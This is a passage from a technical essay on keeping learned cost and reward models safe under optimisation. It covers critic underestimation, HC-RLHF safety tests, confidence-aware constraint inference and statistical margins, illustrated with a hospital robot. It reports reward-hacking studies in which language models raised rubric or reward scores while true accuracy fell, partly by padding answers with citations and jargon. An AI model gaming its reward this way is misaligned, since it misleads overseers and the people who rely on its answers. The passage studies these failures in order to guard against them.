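| 10 | 97.5% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Tightening the limit to 1 lowers the chance to 50% for ten policies, but with a hundred policies it is back up to 99.9%. A margin wide enough for one policy may therefore be much too narrow for a policy selected through a long search.

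The example exaggerates by making the errors independent. Similar policies visit similar places, so the model's errors on them tend to be similar. If all ten shared the same error, the chance would be 31%, as for a single policy. The extreme case is a constant error. If the model makes every cost 1 too low, all ten policies have estimates of 1.5 and pass the fixed limit without any search. A constant error is harmless when an agent only picks the top-ranked output, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out for rewards.

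### Measured cases

An agent can underestimate harm even when its cost function is perfect. Many algorithms train a cost critic, a network that predicts the total cost still to come. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions from two standard algorithms with true totals averaged over 1,000 episodes. In several simulated environments, the predictions were consistently too low during training, even though the simulators supplied the correct cost of each step.

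When the agent is over its limit, it looks for the action with the lowest predicted cost, which tends to be an action whose cost is underestimated. Suppose two actions both truly lead to a cost of 2, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 1 or 3. The lower prediction is 1 three times in four, so it averages 1.5. The critic uses that figure to predict the cost of earlier states, which spreads the error to them.

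Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, stores the unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It reduces the extra cost when predictions become too high. They report far fewer violations at a similar reward. The memory is empty until the agent has visited an unsafe state, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so on a hospital ward.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several critics and uses their mean prediction plus k standard deviations. If the critics put Ana's total at 1.6 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, then k = 2 gives 2.2, which is over her limit. This catches errors on which the critics disagree. It would miss the error if they all learned from a nurse whose scores were 2 too low, because their predictions would agree.

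The most dramatic recent cases involve learned rewards. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model learned to answer medical questions by maximising a rubric-based score. A separate measure of quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then fell while the rubric score kept climbing to 72%. On a set of science questions, quality fell 22 percentage points from its peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose accuracy on 320 test questions dropped by 43 percentage points during training. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four, while its answers grew longer and gained citations and legal jargon.

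A limit reduces this pressure somewhat, because once the estimated cost is within the limit, the multiplier falls and the agent gains little by lowering the estimate further. But the reward still favours policies that use up the limit, and an underestimate lets the agent incur more actual cost while the estimate stays within it. The standard cost model's failure on the simulated Button task, described earlier, fits this pattern.

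How far training can safely go depends on how much data the model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among options with normally distributed true rewards, using noisy comparisons. They prove that the gain over a reference policy is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of options relevant to a given request. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, which measures how far training has moved the agent. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the agent further from the reference policy has no guaranteed benefit and risks exploiting the model's errors.

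In the experiments, a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true reward grew almost exactly with √log M. With p = 1, going from Ana's 50 comparisons to 5,000 raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 9.2, which would let the policy move only twice as far, for a gain about 41% larger. The law concerns rewards, so these figures are at best a rough guide for a harm limit, but a robot relying on 50 comparisons should probably stay close to what the porter already does.

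The same proofs partly address this bias by using a score equal to the expected true reward given all the comparisons. With this score, the chosen option's true reward matches its score on average. In the ten-policy example, someone who knew in advance that every policy costs 2.5 would ignore the noisy estimates. To use such a score, however, the hospital would have to know how costs vary between policies before it collected any data, and a wrong assumption about that would bring the bias back.

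### Guarantees for many people

Each person's limit needs its own margin. If 20 people each have a 95% guarantee and the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 guarantees hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% failure rate by 20, so each person needs a 99.75% guarantee. The joint 95% guarantee then holds whether or not the errors are independent.

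| People | Chance that all 95% guarantees hold | Guarantee each needs for a joint 95% | Margin, in standard errors | Answers per person needed to keep the original margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 1.64 | 1× |
| 20 | 36% | 99.75% | 2.81 | 2.9× |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.95% | 3.29 | 4.0× |

The last two columns assume normal errors. If the standard error of each person's estimated cost is 0.25, going from one person to 20 raises the margin from 0.41 to 0.70 and lowers the tightened limit from 1.59 to 1.30. The margin grows more slowly as more people are added, which fits Latham and Moharrami's finding that extra groups barely loosen their bounds. But everyone's limit tightens at once, so it becomes harder to find a policy that meets all the limits.

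The hospital might decide it doesn't need the joint guarantee, because Ana's 95% guarantee protects her equally well however many other patients there are. But with 20 such guarantees, an average of one patient could be over their limit, and the hospital wouldn't know which one. The hospital might accept that if the harm is a brief noise, but not if it is a broken bone.

The guarantees are also probably not independent when everyone shares a cost model. If one bad batch of labels makes the model underestimate costs for all 20 people, their guarantees fail together. The chance that all 20 hold could then be as high as 95%, but a failure would affect the whole ward.

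### HC-RLHF: train cautiously, then test

The chatbot method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, called HC-RLHF, deals with the ten-policy problem by testing the winner on data that played no part in the search. Like Safe RLHF, it learns separate reward and cost models. It then splits the available prompts in two. The first part trains the chatbot under a pessimistic constraint:

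average cost + K(δ) × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

where τ is the limit and δ the permitted chance of failure. K(δ) combines two statistical margins, one for the small batches used in training and one for the size of the later test. The researchers multiplied them by 4 and 2, values that worked well in practice, because an algorithm that checks many candidates on the same data becomes overconfident.

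The second part of the prompts provides the safety test. The finished chatbot answers them, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the average:

average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

Here m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the chatbot. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 10%, the margin is only about 2% of a standard deviation.

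The researchers trained three small language models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared their answers to 100 new prompts with those of models trained by Safe RLHF.

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
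| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The lead on harmlessness, 46 to 29, is modest for so few prompts. If the two LLaMA models were equally harmless, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

HC-RLHF's guarantee was tested in 30 runs on the smallest model with δ = 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. On LLaMA3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five limits tried, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, though each was run only once.

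The guarantee assumes that the average cost is close to normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts, and that the prompts in use resemble those in the test. The larger assumption is that the cost model is right. "Safe" in the theorem means that the *learned* cost is within the limit on average, and the 30 trials used the same cost model on their separate prompts. If a model puts Ana's cost at 2 when it is really 4, the robot will pass this test no matter how many deliveries the hospital adds.

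HC-RLHF's zero point is a particular weakness because the method trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels that anchor Safe RLHF's costs. A limit of zero therefore doesn't correspond to any judgement about what is harmless. HC-RLHF also sets a single limit on the average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead.

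*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) checks cost models against human verdicts on 1,000 prompts, which is closer to what a hospital needs. Ana could score 100 randomly chosen deliveries by the finished robot, and the hospital could run the safety test on her scores rather than the model's. If her scores have a standard deviation of 1, the margin for a 95% guarantee is 0.17. It rises to 0.29 if the guarantee must hold for 20 patients at once. Scoring would take each patient about twelve minutes, at seven seconds a score. The test would account for the model's errors, but not for harm that Ana can't see.

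### Confidence in inferred constraints

Constraints learned from demonstrations need margins too, because a few demonstrations are consistent with many possible constraints. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the designer chooses a confidence level, and the algorithm infers a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

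Ordinary ICRL gives each path one estimate of the probability that it is allowed. CA-ICRL instead gives a beta distribution over possible values of that probability and uses a value near the bottom of the range. Suppose the recordings supply the equivalent of four examples in favour of a path and none against. The average of the distribution is 0.83, but at 90% confidence the method uses 0.63. With 49 examples in favour, these figures rise to 0.98 and 0.95, so the constraint loosens automatically as supporting evidence accumulates.

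The hospital can also use this to test whether it has enough recordings. It chooses a confidence level and a minimum reward, then records more trips if the robot can't earn that reward under the inferred constraint. On a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, violations occurred in fewer than 20% of runs with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with more demonstrations. At 70% confidence, violations were below 30% on four of five simulated robots. The fifth, a pendulum task, was hard for every method. Raising the confidence on the walking robot reduced both violations and reward.

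The violation rate is an imperfect check on the confidence level, because a constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to no violations or to a violation on every run. A 70% chance that the constraint is strict enough therefore doesn't mean that 30% of runs will break the true constraint.

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness in outcomes, which can occur even when the constraint is known, for instance if the trolley skids. Their method, UAICRL, handles this by predicting the whole distribution of total cost and limiting a measure that emphasises the worst outcomes. The second comes from limited data, which the method addresses by generating extra paths that resemble the expert's and the agent's and training the constraint on those too.

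The tests used three small grids where the agent made a random move 1% of the time. The table shows how often the trained agents broke the true constraint.

| Grid | Anwar and colleagues' method | Earlier method that models thin data only | UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 35% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 | 63% | 45% | 34% |

The improvement is large, but the method still broke the constraint in a third of runs on the last grid, which would rule it out for use on a ward. Xu and Liu also say that the method lacks a rigorous theory, so unlike CA-ICRL, it doesn't let users choose a confidence level. Zhang and colleagues point out that both methods still require the agent to try things out while it learns.

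### Updating the model as the policy changes

A cost model is most reliable for behaviour like that in its training data, and the robot moves away from that behaviour as it trains. Suppose the robot discovers a shortcut past Ana's door that no recorded delivery used. The model estimates the shortcut's cost to Ana at 0.5, when the true cost is 3. Asking her about a few of the new deliveries would correct the estimate, but the robot would then find the next underestimated route, and the hospital would have to ask again.

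PbCRL's second stage is an update of this kind, and on the Goal task the agent met the limit only with that stage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows the decline in true quality, but each round helps less than the one before. Updates also come late, because Ana has to experience the shortcut's harm before she can report it, unless she can judge deliveries in a simulation.

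The agent can instead start from behaviour already known to be safe and expand from there. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent doesn't know the costs and sees only noisy versions of them, yet it must stay within its limit in every episode. It does this with pessimistic cost estimates, which can come down as it gathers data. To begin, it needs one policy whose expected cost it already knows. The hospital could use the porter's usual route, provided someone has measured that route's cost for each patient.

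### What each method protects against

| Method | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit tightened by e/(1 − γ) | Any error up to e, under every policy | Places where the error is larger than e |
| Several critics, mean plus k standard deviations | Errors on which the critics disagree | Errors they share |
| HC-RLHF's separate test | Policies that passed by luck during training | Errors in the cost model |
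| The same test on the person's own scores | Errors in the cost model | Harm the person can't report |
| CA-ICRL | Too few demonstrations | Harm the demonstrators do themselves |
| UAICRL | Random outcomes and thin data, without a guarantee | The same harm by demonstrators |
| Updating the cost model | Errors the policy has already exploited | Harm done before the update |

A hospital could combine these methods by training the robot with pessimistic costs and then testing it on patients' own scores. Only the test supports the guarantee, so the engineers can choose the training margin by trial and error. But testing new robots until one passes weakens the guarantee. If the engineers train up to ten unsafe robots, each with a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, and deploy the first that passes, the chance that they deploy an unsafe robot is about 40%.
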